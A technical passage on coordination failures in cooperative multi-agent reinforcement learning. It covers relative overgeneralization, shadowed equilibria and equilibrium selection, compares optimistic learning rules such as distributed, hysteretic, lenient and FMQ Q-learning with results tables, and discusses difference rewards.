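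Action shadowing is a slightly broader term. In *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, Fulda and Ventura identify it as one of three causes of failed coordination, along with poor individual behaviour and the difficulty of choosing between equilibria. An agent's action in the best joint action is shadowed if another action looks better to that agent. The other action need not belong to an equilibrium. In the climbing game, c shadows a although c is not part of any equilibrium, and the agents reach the equilibrium at 7 only afterwards, by moving from c to b. Wei and Luke list the climbing game as a case of relative overgeneralization, but it doesn't strictly fit their inequality, because the column agent's average for b, −7.67, is lower than its average for a.

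Matignon and colleagues define a shadowed equilibrium by worst-case rather than average reward. A joint action shadows an equilibrium if one agent's departure from the equilibrium can lead to a lower reward than any single agent's departure from that joint action. In the climbing game, (c, c) shadows both equilibria because one agent leaving either equilibrium can bring the reward down to −30, while one agent leaving (c, c) can bring it down only to 0.

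Shadowing in this sense and relative overgeneralization can each occur without the other. In the penalty game with $k=-5$, a departure from (a, a) can give −5 and a departure from (b, b) never gives less than 0, so (b, b) shadows (a, a). But a averages 1.67 against a random partner and b averages 0.67, so averaging favours the right action. In Wei and Luke's game, the worst departure from either equilibrium gives 0, so neither shadows the other, yet averaging favours the wrong action.

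Plain miscoordination is a separate problem that arises when two solutions are equally good but fail if the agents mix them, as in the game where two agents receive 10 if they pick the same action and 0 if they don't. Both actions average 5 against a random partner, so neither looks worse than it should, and the agents only have to settle on the same one. Matignon and colleagues call this the Pareto-selection problem, after the economist's term for an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off.

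| Game | Best action averages worse against a random partner | Best equilibrium is shadowed | Best solutions that don't mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to receive 10, otherwise 0 | no | no | yes |
| Wei and Luke's game | yes | no | no |
| Climbing game | yes | yes | no |
| Penalty game, $k=-5$ | no | yes | yes |
| Penalty game, $k=-100$ | yes | yes | yes |

Miscoordination can also stay hidden until the team changes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes two agents that score 1 if they send the same symbol and 0 otherwise. Two training runs may settle on different symbols. Each trained pair scores perfectly, but a pair with one agent from each run scores 0.

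### Are three actions necessary?

Wei and Luke say that relative overgeneralization can arise only if each agent has at least three actions. They suggest this is one reason it received little attention in multi-agent learning, where test problems tended to have few actions. The claim is correct for two agents when the partner chooses actions uniformly at random, and the proof is short.

Give each agent two actions, a and b, and let both agents receive $A$ for (a, a), $B$ for (a, b), $C$ for (b, a) and $D$ for (b, b). Let (a, a) be the best joint action, so $A > D$. The worse equilibrium must be (b, b), because from either mixed pair one agent could switch and reach $A$. Relative overgeneralization requires b to average better than a for both agents:

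$$\text{row agent: } C + D > A + B, \qquad \text{column agent: } B + D > A + C.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels $B$ and $C$ and leaves $D > A$, which contradicts the assumption, so at most one agent can be misled. With $A=10$, $B=-30$, $C=0$ and $D=5$, for example, the row agent averages −10 for a and 2.5 for b, so it prefers b. The column agent averages 5 for a and −12.5 for b, so it prefers a. Once the column agent plays a, the row agent does better by also playing a, and they reach 10.

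The claim fails with three agents. Let each agent either act or not act, and let the shared reward depend on how many act:

| Number of agents that act | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 5 | 0 | −30 | 10 |

All three acting is the best equilibrium, and nobody acting is a worse one, since a single agent that starts to act lowers the reward from 5 to 0. If the two teammates choose at random, neither acts with probability 1/4, one acts with probability 1/2 and both act with probability 1/4. The averages are

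$$\text{act: } \tfrac14(0) + \tfrac12(-30) + \tfrac14(10) = -12.5, \qquad \text{don't act: } \tfrac14(5) + \tfrac12(0) + \tfrac14(-30) = -6.25.$$

Even with only two actions each, not acting looks better to all three agents. In the two-agent proof, mismatches affected the values of both actions equally, so they cancelled out. Here, the −30 penalty has a probability of one half if an agent acts and only one quarter if it doesn't. Acting becomes the better choice only when each teammate acts more than 61% of the time.

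Wei and Luke tested only two-agent games, so the error doesn't affect their experiments. But the three-action rule would be falsely reassuring for a system of many on-off valves or switches.

The proof also depends on the partner choosing at random. Even with two agents and two actions, a partner that already tends to play b can make b the better reply. The agents' behaviour early in training then determines which solution they reach. In *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*, Panait, Tuyls and Luke (2008) model learning with equations from evolutionary game theory to study basins of attraction, the sets of starting behaviours that lead to each solution.

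### Which equilibrium do learners select?

Equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium learners reach when a game has several. When agents share a reward, the best joint action is always an equilibrium, but Garrido-Merchán proves that other equilibria can be arbitrarily worse.

The proof uses a simplified penalty game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. They receive 0 if both choose 0, $K$ if both choose 1, and $-P$ if they differ, where $K$ and $P$ are positive. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium because an agent that switches alone lowers the reward to $-P$. The best reward, $K$, can be arbitrarily large.

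Garrido-Merchán attributes such failures to the difference between payoff dominance and risk dominance, two criteria from Harsanyi and Selten. The payoff-dominant equilibrium has the highest payoff. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the safer choice for agents that are unsure what the others will do. In a game between two agents with two actions each, it is the equilibrium with the larger product of the agents' losses from deviating unilaterally. According to Garrido-Merchán, independent learners that explore will in many settings end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium, a behaviour known as relative overgeneralization.

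This explanation does not fit the game in the proof. An agent that deviates alone from the good equilibrium loses $K+P$, while one that deviates alone from the bad equilibrium loses only $P$, so the good equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. An agent does better by choosing 1 whenever its partner does so with probability above $P/(K+2P)$, which is always less than one half. The right action therefore scores better on average against a partner that chooses at random, however large the penalty. Risk dominance also cannot favour the worse equilibrium in any other two-agent, two-action game with a shared reward. If the better equilibrium pays $A$, the worse one $D$ and the two mismatches $B$ and $C$, the product of the agents' losses from deviating alone is $(A-B)(A-C)$ at the better equilibrium and $(D-B)(D-C)$ at the worse one. The first product is always larger because $A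 > D$ and neither mismatch pays more than $D$. Garrido-Merchán's game proves that a bad equilibrium exists but gives no reason to expect learners to choose it.

Garrido-Merchán gives a numerical example of noisy learners choosing the safe equilibrium in a stag hunt, a game in which the agents' rewards can differ. Two hunters receive 4 each if both hunt stag and 3 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter receives 1 and the other 3. The agents use log-linear learning, in which one agent at a time reconsiders its action and usually chooses the better reply, but occasionally makes a mistake. At a low level of noise, the agents hunt hare 99.995% of the time.

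With a shared reward, log-linear learning would lead to the best joint action. As the noise vanishes, it settles on the joint action that maximises a quantity called the potential, and the shared reward is itself a potential. Even in the climbing game, the agents would eventually spend nearly all their time at the joint action worth 11. Getting there from 7 might take very long, because every route that changes one agent's action at a time passes through a joint action worth 0 or less. Independent Q-learners differ in that they average over everything their partner tries instead of replying to its current action, and they usually stop exploring.

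A cautious choice can also be the best one available rather than a failure of learning. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two rescuers who each get a private signal about which of two doors hides a victim. Each signal is correct 80% of the time. The rescuers score 10 if both enter the right door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and −20 if they split up. Following the signals averages −0.4, while always entering the same agreed door averages 0, so they do best by ignoring their signals. If the score for splitting up is only −2, following the signals averages 5.36 and is the better choice. In the ten-node example, whether the safe setting is right likewise depends on why the teammates make errors. It is right if the errors come from faulty hardware that will never be more than 90% reliable, but it gives up a better result if they come from learning and will disappear.

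### How often ordinary Q-learners fail

Matignon and colleagues ran independent Q-learning on both of Claus and Boutilier's games after tuning its exploration by trial and error. In the climbing game, the agents learned the best joint action in only 16% of 500 trials. In the penalty game, they succeeded in 100% of trials with no penalty and in 97% with $k=-100$. Without the penalty, the agents only have to break a tie between two equally good pairs of actions, and declining exploration was enough for that.

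The 97% depends heavily on the tuning. The agents chose actions by the softmax rule, under which an action's probability is proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\tau}$. A high temperature $\tau$ makes the choice nearly random, and a low one makes the agent pick its highest-valued action almost every time. Matignon and colleagues multiplied the temperature by a fixed factor after each round and measured success over 1,000 trials of 3,000 rounds. These are the results for $k=-100$ and a starting temperature of 5,000, along with the time it takes for the temperature to fall below 10:

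| Factor per round | Rounds until the temperature falls below 10 | Trials that reached a best joint action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 619 | 61.7% |
| 0.995 | 1,240 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 2,069 | 96.6% |
| 0.998 | more than 3,000 | 73.4% |

The game and the learning rule are the same in every row. If exploration ends within 60 rounds, the agents keep the low value estimates for a and c that they formed while their partner was acting randomly. If it lasts too long, they are probably still disrupting each other's learning when the trial stops. The starting temperature mattered much less. With a factor of 0.995, success stayed between 84% and 85.3% for starting temperatures of 100, 500 and 5,000. A designer who didn't already know the best joint action could not easily tell a good schedule from a bad one, because the agents' behavior settles in either case.

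These results also limit what can be concluded from averages against a random partner. At $k=-100$, a and c each start with an average of −30, yet agents nearly always settled on one of them when exploration declined slowly. As exploration declines, each agent's partner becomes more predictable, which changes how the actions compare. In their main runs, Matignon and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.9, which makes each estimate little more than the latest reward, so a few lucky matches can outweigh a long history of penalties.

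Success rates in the climbing game also vary between experiments. Wei and Luke's Q-learners found the best joint action in 1,661 of 10,000 runs, almost the same share as the earlier 16%. But in Sullivan, Panait and colleagues' *Can Good Learners Always Compensate for Poor Learners?* (2005), ordinary learners found it in about 463 of every 1,000 runs. These learners had 7,500 rounds instead of 1,000, a much slower decline in exploration and a learning rate of 0.05. Exploring for longer seems to help, but more than half of the runs still failed. In the penalty game with $k=-10$, where the safe action has only a slight advantage against a random partner, learners in both studies succeeded in more than 99.9% of runs.

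The number of agents matters most when the rewards are noisy. Matignon and colleagues extended the penalty game to teams of two to five. When the agents play only a and c, the team receives 10 if at least half play a and −100 if too few do. Playing b instead of a gives a smaller reward without the risk of the penalty. With fixed rewards and a carefully chosen schedule, independent Q-learners succeeded in every trial at all four team sizes. When the reward for b varied at random, they succeeded in 100% of trials with two agents and 98% with three, but 6% with four and 10% with five, although the larger teams had more rounds to learn.

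### A safe choice several moves earlier

When a task has several states, agents can also avoid a risky situation before they reach it. Matignon and colleagues tested this with a game that Boutilier introduced in 1999. It has two agents and two actions per state:

- In the opening state, agent 1 alone decides where the team goes next, either to a coordination state or to a safe state.
- In the coordination state, the team receives 10 if the two agents pick the same action and a penalty $k$ if they don't.
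- In the safe state, the team receives 7 whatever the agents do.

Both routes take the same number of moves, so discounting doesn't affect the choice. With no penalty, independent Q-learners took the route to 10 in all 200 trials. With $k=-100$, they learned the route to 10 in 6% of trials and the route to 7 in the other 94%.

Each agent has only two actions in each state, but agent 1 effectively has three plans: go to the coordination state and play a, go there and play b, or stay away. Staying away is the safe plan, and a reader who counted only the actions in each state would miss it.

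The exploration rate explains why the penalty was so damaging. If agent 2 matches with probability $m$, the coordination state is worth $10m - 100(1-m)$ to agent 1, which exceeds the safe route's 7 only if $m$ is above 97.3%. Matignon and colleagues had each agent pick an action at random 5% of the time throughout training. Half of those random picks are the matching action anyway, so even a partner that had fully learned its part would match only 97.5% of the time, making the coordination state worth only 7.25 on average. With their learning rate of 0.1, one mismatch lowers agent 1's estimate by almost 11 points. After that, agent 1 prefers the safe route and enters the coordination state only when it explores, so it seldom gets the chance to correct the estimate.

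Wei and Luke's version of the game has a penalty of −10 and a safe reward of 5, so the risky route is better when the partner matches more than 75% of the time. Their Q-learners solved this version in all 10,000 runs.

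## Learning rules that give bad outcomes less weight

Ordinary Q-learners abandon the best action in the climbing game because penalties caused by their partners lower its estimated value. The oldest remedy is to give bad outcomes less weight, on the premise that a teammate was probably at fault. If each node in the ten-node, two-setting example is right 90% of the time, at least one of a node's teammates is wrong in 94% of failed rounds, while the node itself is wrong in only 15%. In a team of two, the teammate is wrong in only 53% of failed rounds, so the premise is more reliable in larger teams.

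The premise fails if the environment produced the bad outcome at random, or if the teammate's error is permanent. The penalty is then a lasting part of the action's expected return, and a node that gives it less weight overvalues the action. Giving less weight to penalties caused by the node's own errors does less harm. If rewards are not random, a wrong action never produces the best outcome, so a node that learns only from good outcomes will not learn to prefer it.

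### Keeping only improvements

Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000, takes the premise to its limit. After receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, agent $i$ applies

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max\left\{Q_i(s,a_i),\; r+\gamma\max_{u}Q_i(s',u)\right\}.$$

When an action leads to a better result than the agent's current estimate, the agent replaces the estimate with that result. It ignores worse results. The estimate is therefore the best result the action has led to so far.

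The second part of the rule is that each agent keeps its current choice until another action has a strictly higher estimate. This is needed because agents that remember only the best results can't distinguish between equally good solutions. In the penalty game, a and c would both eventually have an estimate of 10, and agents that broke the tie at random would often choose different actions. Under the rule, the first time both agents play a, their estimates for it rise to 10 in the same round and they both switch to it. If they later play c together while exploring, c only ties with a, so neither agent switches.

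Lauer and Riedmiller proved that this procedure finds the best joint policy in deterministic cooperative games, where the same joint action in the same state always has the same result. The agents can keep exploring throughout because a teammate's exploratory action can't lower an estimate.

Suppose every estimate starts at −1 in the ten-node example with the safe setting. The first time all ten nodes are right, their estimates of the right setting rise to 0 and they all switch to it. Under this rule, no later failure drives them back to the safe setting. But the rule does not make the first success come sooner, and ten nodes choosing at random among three settings are all right only once in 59,049 rounds on average.

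The starting estimates matter far more than in ordinary Q-learning. If they started at 0 in this example, no reward could exceed them and the nodes would learn nothing. Wei and Luke therefore start their own optimistic learners at the lowest reward the game can give, so the designer has to know that reward in advance.

### Two learning rates

Matignon and colleagues introduced hysteretic Q-learning in 2007 so that agents would not be completely blind to penalties. Let $\delta = r + \gamma \max_u Q_i(s',u) - Q_i(s,a_i)$ be the gap between the new evidence and the old estimate. The agent uses a large learning rate $\alpha$ for good news and a small one, $\beta$, for bad news:

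$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a_i) + \begin{cases}\alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge 0\\ \beta\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0.\end{cases}$$

With $\beta=\alpha$ this is ordinary Q-learning, and with $\beta=0$ the estimate never falls.

Suppose an agent in the climbing game has an estimate of 5 for action a. It plays a twice. The first time its partner plays b and both receive −30, and the second time the partner also plays a and both receive 11. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.01$, the estimate changes as follows:

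| Rule | Start | After −30 | After 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 1.5 | 2.45 |
| Hysteretic | 5 | 4.65 | 5.29 |
| Optimistic (distributed) | 5 | 5 | 11 |

The ordinary learner needs five matches to recover from one mismatch, and the hysteretic learner needs one.

Whether the method works depends on the ratio of the two rates. If an agent's partner chooses at random and the learning rates are small, each estimate settles where the upward and downward corrections balance. With $\alpha$ ten times $\beta$, the row agent's estimates settle at about 6.7 for a, 4.8 for b and 4.2 for c, and the column agent's at 6.7, 3.3 and 5.4. Both agents now prefer a, which had the lowest average for the row agent under the ordinary rule. By the same calculation, both agents prefer a only if $\beta$ is less than one seventh of $\alpha$. The designer can't calculate this threshold without knowing the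 payoffs.

### Forgiveness that cools

A fixed ratio leaves the agent permanently overoptimistic. Lenient learning, which Panait, Sullivan and Luke introduced in 2006, starts out forgiving and gradually stops. In Wei and Luke's version, every action has its own temperature $T$, which starts at 50. For a task with one state, each round goes like this:

1. The agent picks an action by the softmax rule, using the average temperature of its actions. Once that average falls below 2, it simply takes the action with the highest estimate.
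2. If the reward is at least as high as the action's estimate, the agent updates the estimate in the ordinary way.
3. If the reward is lower, the agent makes the update only with probability $1-e^{-1/(\theta T)}$ and otherwise ignores the result.
4. The agent multiplies the temperature of the action it took by 0.995.

With the forgiveness setting $\theta$ at its default of 1, the agent accepts about 2% of bad results at first, 39% after using the action about 640 times, and 86% after about 920. In tasks with several states, agents visit the early states most often, so the temperatures of those states would fall before later rewards could affect the value estimates there. Wei and Luke slow this cooling by mixing a tenth of the next state's average temperature into the current state's.

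The switch to greedy choice in step 1 prevents a failure called optimal policy destruction. In one run without the switch, on a noisy climbing game, both agents rated action a highest after about 2,000 rounds. But they kept exploring after they had stopped giving bad outcomes less weight, and by about round 2,500 the penalties had pushed them back to action c.

### Weighting the best reward by how often it recurs

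Kapetanakis and Kudenko's frequency maximum Q-value (FMQ) heuristic, from 2002, uses how often an action's highest reward recurs. If that reward recurs often, the low rewards in between are probably due to teammates, but if it hardly ever recurs, it was probably luck. When the agent chooses an action, the original method adds a bonus to each action's estimate, equal to the highest reward the action has earned multiplied by how often that reward occurs and by a weight that the designer sets.

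In the recursive version by Matignon and colleagues, the agent keeps three numbers for each action: an ordinary running average $Q$, the best reward so far $Q_{\max}$, and the frequency $F$ with which the best reward occurs. It rates the action at

$$E(a) = (1-F(a))\,Q(a) + F(a)\,Q_{\max}(a).$$

The frequency is a running average with a small learning rate, so a few exploratory moves by a teammate barely change it. Unlike a lenient learner, the agent doesn't inevitably become less optimistic. If the team coordinates and the rewards are fixed, $F$ stays close to 1.

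A partly random climbing game shows how the rules differ. When both agents play b, they receive 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of a steady 7. All other payoffs stay the same, so the best joint action is still (a, a), at 11. If both agents always played b, they would come to value it as follows:

| Rule | Value of b | Better than 11? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, or lenient after cooling | 7 | no |
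| Recursive FMQ | 10.5 | no |
| Hysteretic, ten to one | 12.7 | yes |
| Optimistic (distributed) | 14 | yes |

Recursive FMQ only just gets the order right. If the lucky reward were 20 and came 35% of the time, b would still average 7, but recursive FMQ would value it at 11.55, above the best joint action's 11.

### How the rules compare

Matignon and colleagues ran these rules on three versions of the climbing game, including a fully random one in which the payoffs vary throughout the table. Each figure is the share of 500 trials that ended at the best joint action:

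| Rule | Fixed rewards | Partly random | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Distributed Q-learning performs as its proof guarantees but fails when a single cell becomes random. Hysteretic learners mostly still succeed with one random cell, even though they would overvalue action b if they played it for long, presumably because they often settle on action a first. They needed a carefully tuned decline in exploration, whereas distributed Q-learning and recursive FMQ worked with a constant exploration rate.

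The penalty game for larger teams gives the same picture. With fixed rewards, every rule in the table below succeeded in at least 91% of trials at all team sizes, and distributed Q-learning never failed. When the reward for the safe action varied at random, the results were:

| Agents | Ordinary | Distributed | Hysteretic | Recursive FMQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 98% | 0% | 98% | 99% |
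| 4 | 6% | 0% | 14% | 92% |
| 5 | 10% | 0% | 56% | 94% |

Recursive FMQ performs best here, but it works only in tasks with a single state. In Boutilier's game, which has several states, the distributed and hysteretic learners both took the risky route to a reward of 10 in every trial when rewards were fixed and the mismatch penalty was −100. Matignon and colleagues then replaced the safe route's fixed reward of 7 with an even chance of 14 or 0. The distributed learners took the safe route every time, even without a mismatch penalty, because their estimate of its value reflected only the higher reward. With the penalty, the hysteretic learners took the risky route in 39% of trials and ordinary learners did so in 12%.

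Wei and Luke later compared lenient learning with its rivals on twelve two-agent games, with 10,000 runs per game. They counted a policy as correct if it is optimal in the states the agents actually reach. Their comparison includes SOoN (Swing between Optimistic or Neutral), which extends recursive FMQ to tasks with several states. Four of the games show the pattern:

| Game | Ordinary | Distributed | Hysteretic | SOoN | Lenient |
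|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing, fixed rewards | 17% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Climbing, partly random | 18% | 28% | 75% | 100% | 99% |
| Climbing, fully random | 18% | 39% | 26% | 87% | 90% |
| Random moves between states | 53% | 23% | 27% | 52% | 73% |

Lenient learning was in the statistical top group for correct policies in eleven of the twelve games, three more than SOoN. By the stricter standard of choosing well in every state, including those the agents would never reach, it was in the top group in eight games, two more than distributed Q-learning. This is the best record of any rule here, although Wei and Luke were testing their own method and tuned every method separately for each game. The best forgiveness setting was $10^7$ for the climbing game with fixed rewards, 1,000 for the partly random version and 10 for the fully random one. The best setting therefore depends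 on how random the rewards are, which the agents are not told.

The most worrying result for optimistic methods is in the last row of the table, where distributed and hysteretic learners both did much worse than ordinary Q-learners when chance affected which state came next.

### When penalties mark real damage

In most of these games, the penalty matters only because it interferes with learning. On a real machine it may stand for a collision, so the number of collisions the learned policy causes matters too. Matignon and colleagues report this number for a pursuit task in which two predators chase one prey on a 10-by-10 grid whose edges wrap around. To catch the prey, one predator must move onto its cell while the other stands next to the prey for support. A capture earns both predators 10. Both lose 50 if one attacks without support or if they end up in the same cell. Each move goes as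 intended with probability 0.8 and is otherwise random.

After about 10,000 practice trials, Matignon and colleagues counted the penalties in the last 1,000 test trials of 1,000 steps each, with exploration switched off:

| Rule | Captures per trial | Penalties in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | fewest of all | 2,325 |
| Distributed | about 25 | 6,109 |
| Hysteretic | about 40 | 3,333 |

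The distributed learners earned about 250 per trial from captures and lost about 305 to penalties, so they would have scored better on the task's reward by staying away from the prey. The hysteretic learners netted about 230. They incurred 43% more penalties than the ordinary learners, but their extra captures may well have made up for this.

The largest test was a simulated surface with 270 actuators, each a separate agent, that push a small object towards a goal. The team receives 10 at the goal and loses 50 whenever the object touches the east or west edge. At most 16 actuators affect the object at once, and each acts at random once in a thousand steps, so a random action interferes in at most about 1.6% of steps. The distributed learners still failed to coordinate and kept running the object into the edges. After 300 trials, ordinary Q-learners needed about 20 steps to reach the goal,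 when the best possible was 3, and touched the edges about four times per trial. Hysteretic learners performed similarly but avoided the edges less well, so giving penalties less weight brought no benefit in this test.

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives a mathematical account of what these learners are doing. In place of the average value of its options, an agent uses

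$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log E\left[e^{\lambda Q}\right],$$

where a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to good outcomes. When $\lambda$ is close to 0, this is the ordinary average. The formula is equivalent to imagining that the team acts better than it really does, and paying a charge that grows with the distance between the imagined behaviour and the real one.

In the ten-node example with teammates that are right 90% of the time and never play safe, the right setting averages −0.61, so a node that goes by the average plays safe for −0.5. With $\lambda=1$, the learning rule assigns the right setting a value of −0.49, and the node chooses it. The formula is the same whether the teammates are still learning or their errors come from worn-out hardware. In the first case, the node's choice helps the team towards a reward of 0, but in the second, the node gives up an average of 0.11 per round indefinitely.

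The theory separates teammates from the environment by applying optimism only to the agents' choices and taking an ordinary average over the environment's transitions. A node that learns alone can't make that separation, and the algorithm for such nodes assumes a deterministic environment. In the grid task where ordinary learners tended to settle at the safer point, the new rule led the agents to spend most of their time at the best point. The gain was tiny in a task where two agents keep a ball centred on a table. The new rule's best setting scored 169.2, hysteretic learning 167.9 and ordinary Q-learning 167.1, and individual runs varied by more than these gaps. The paper leaves applications such as autonomous driving and energy management, where penalties would represent real damage, for future work.

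### Optimism in deep learning

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of values with a neural network, usually trained on a memory of past experience. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the older rules still work after this change. They turned the climbing game into a grid world where two firefighters each fetch a piece of equipment and then meet at a fire. Two explosive devices work best and earn a reward of 0.8, two extinguishers earn 0.6, and one of each earns −1. A fire blanket is the safe choice.

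When the firefighters could see each other choose, even fairly cautious hysteretic learners often found the best combination. When they couldn't, the old trade-off returned: learners that gave bad outcomes 90% of the usual weight ended up choosing the blanket, while those that gave them 50% solved the version with fixed rewards but were misled by lucky rewards when rewards were random. Lenient learners were sensitive to how quickly their temperatures fell. They keep a separate temperature for each of roughly 16 million combinations of situation and action. If the temperatures fall slowly, lucky rewards still mislead the agents after 10,000 episodes, and if they fall quickly, a period of miscoordination undoes what the agents have learned.

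Palmer and colleagues' alternative, NUI-DDQN, makes a narrower assumption about blame. It treats an outcome as a teammate's fault only if it is worse than anything that normally happens when the team coordinates:

1. For each type of equipment, the agent records the highest total reward it has seen, and at first sets the lower end of an acceptable interval to the same number.
2. It moves the lower end down a little after an episode whose total comes close to the highest.
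3. It stores an episode only if the total is at or above the lower end and no more than one standard deviation below the recent average for that equipment.
4. It trains on the stored episodes with the ordinary rule, so their bad news counts in full.

In 30 runs per setting, these agents mostly converged on the two explosive devices, even when rewards were random and the choices were hidden. A couple of runs faltered when all the rewards were random. The method requires the penalty for miscoordination to be a lower payoff than any reward the coordinated team can get, and someone has to define in advance which choice an episode counts towards. It is also a poor fit for tasks with rare accidents, because the agent would discard the episodes in which, for example, an explosive device went off in its user's hands.

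Later methods mostly keep the optimism but apply it to different quantities. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) sets negative advantages to zero, so learning makes better-than-average actions more likely and never directly makes an action less likely. This beat strong baselines on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the other six. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) returns to using maximums. Each agent learns a model of which states could come next, depending on what its teammates do, and updates its values towards the best of them.

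In *Optimistic Value Instructors for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues give every agent an optimistic adviser during training. The adviser sees the whole state and learns with a hysteretic rule, but it never acts. The main learner estimates a value for the whole team and focuses more on the joint actions that the advisers recommend. In a small test game, the best pair of actions earns 8 and two safer pairs earn 6. The agents receive −12 if only one of them plays its part in the best pair, and 0 if they mix the two safer pairs. QMIX, a standard team-value method, learned to play a pair worth 6 without advisers and the pair worth 8 with them. In a task with eight predators and a penalty of 2 for attacking alone, QMIX learned nothing useful without advisers but learned to hunt in pairs with them. Performance fell as the advisers gave bad outcomes more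 weight. Li and colleagues warn that learning a separate value for joint actions may take too much data when there are very many of them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use optimism only to decide which actions to try. They argue that a network fits the joint actions it sees most often, so it estimates the best one poorly if agents rarely try it. In one game, QMIX valued the best joint action at −7.76, although its reward was 8. Their method adds a second set of estimates that tracks the best returns and ignores lower ones. Agents use these estimates when they explore, and learn their actual values in the ordinary way. This seems the better design where penalties are real, because a lucky reward wastes some exploration but doesn't directly inflate the values that the final policy relies on. However,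 agents try risky actions more often during training, so they should be trained in a simulator.

Researchers still use the old rules. *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2025) uses hysteretic Q-learning with a memory of past observations as a baseline. In 2026, Maisonhaute and colleagues list the two learning rates among the standard components of multi-agent learning. They also write that hysteretic learning outperforms distributed Q-learning, which is true in random environments but not in deterministic ones.

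### Removing the penalty and putting it back

A designer who controls the reward can change the penalty instead of the learning rule. *CURO* (Shi, Liu and Peng, 2022) first trains the team with a small penalty or none, so that the right action no longer looks dangerous. It then restores the full penalty and continues training from the learned values and the stored experience. Without the stored experience, the first failures under the full penalty would quickly undo the learned values. If the team still fails, the process is repeated with a slightly larger starting penalty. One easier task with a reduced penalty was enough in every experiment but one, which needed two.

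Shi and colleagues made the predator task harder by requiring three of 16 predators to attack at once. Plain QMIX and two more flexible team-value methods learned nothing useful, but QMIX with the curriculum solved the task. They also trained teams to fight in the video game StarCraft, with a penalty for losing units. With the curriculum, the teams won nearly all their battles on four maps, while plain QMIX failed on all four.

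The StarCraft teams also suffered less damage than QMIX teams trained with no penalty for losses, and won almost as reliably. The final stage of training restored the penalty, so the agents learned to avoid the damage it penalized. In the early stage, agents have no reason to prevent losses because they are not penalized for them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real machine.

The method needs a separate penalty term that the designer can reduce. In the ten-node example with the safe setting, the designer could raise the reward for a wrong node from −1 to −0.5. The right setting would then average at least as much reward as the safe one, however unreliable the teammates were. But a node would still gain from being right only when its nine teammates were right too, so the team would have to reach its first success by chance.

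## Rewarding each node for the difference it makes

Another remedy leaves the learning rule alone and changes the reward, so that a penalty reaches only the nodes that could have prevented it. Under a difference reward, each node receives the shared reward minus what the team would have received if that node had taken a default action:

$$D_i = R(\mathbf{a}) - R(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i).$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ denotes the teammates' actions, and $c_i$ is node $i$'s default action, which can also stand for leaving the node out.

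Take the ten-node example with two settings, and count a removed node as right. If each node is right 90% of the time, the rounds divide as follows:

| Nodes in error | Share of rounds | Shared reward | Difference reward of a wrong node | Difference reward of a right node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0 | – | 0 |
| One | 39% | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Two or more | 26% | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A correct node never receives a penalty. If node 10 alone is wrong, it gets −1 and the other nine get 0, so their rewards don't push them away from the right setting. But if two nodes are wrong, both get 0, because correcting either one alone would still leave the team with −1.

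The right setting now earns an average reward of 0 and the wrong one $-p^9$, so the gain from choosing the right setting is $p^9$, as it was under the shared reward. When the team plays at random, a node on the wrong setting gets −1 in only one round in 512 on average. A single −1 is enough to show that the setting is wrong, and a node's estimate of the right setting never falls, but informative rounds are as rare as before.

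Difference rewards do far better when the shared reward counts the errors. If the team receives the negative of the fraction of nodes in error, a wrong node's difference reward is $-1/n$ and a right node's is 0, whatever its teammates do. In a team of a thousand, a node then needs only one trial of each setting to tell which is right, compared with about 2,000 of each when it learns from the shared reward. This is consistent with Bagnell and Ng's lower limit, which covers only methods that learn from the shared reward alone. A difference reward requires a second evaluation of the reward function for every node, which provides the extra information.

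Errors by several nodes at once need a different kind of comparison. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the team's reward as a sum of parts. A particular group of $k$ agents must act together to earn each part, and the paper calls $k$ the credit assignment level. With 1 added to every reward, the ten-node example has a single part, at level ten. Replacing two nodes' actions at a time would reveal a pair that erred together, but ten nodes form 45 pairs and 1,023 groups in total.

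### Alignment and sensitivity

The theory behind difference rewards comes from Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, who asked which private rewards would lead a large group of independent learners to serve a common goal. They set two requirements:

- **Alignment**, which they call being "factored": if one node changes its action and the others don't, its private reward rises exactly when the team's reward rises.
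- **Sensitivity**, which they call "learnability": the private reward changes a lot when the node changes its own action, compared with how much it changes when the other nodes change theirs.

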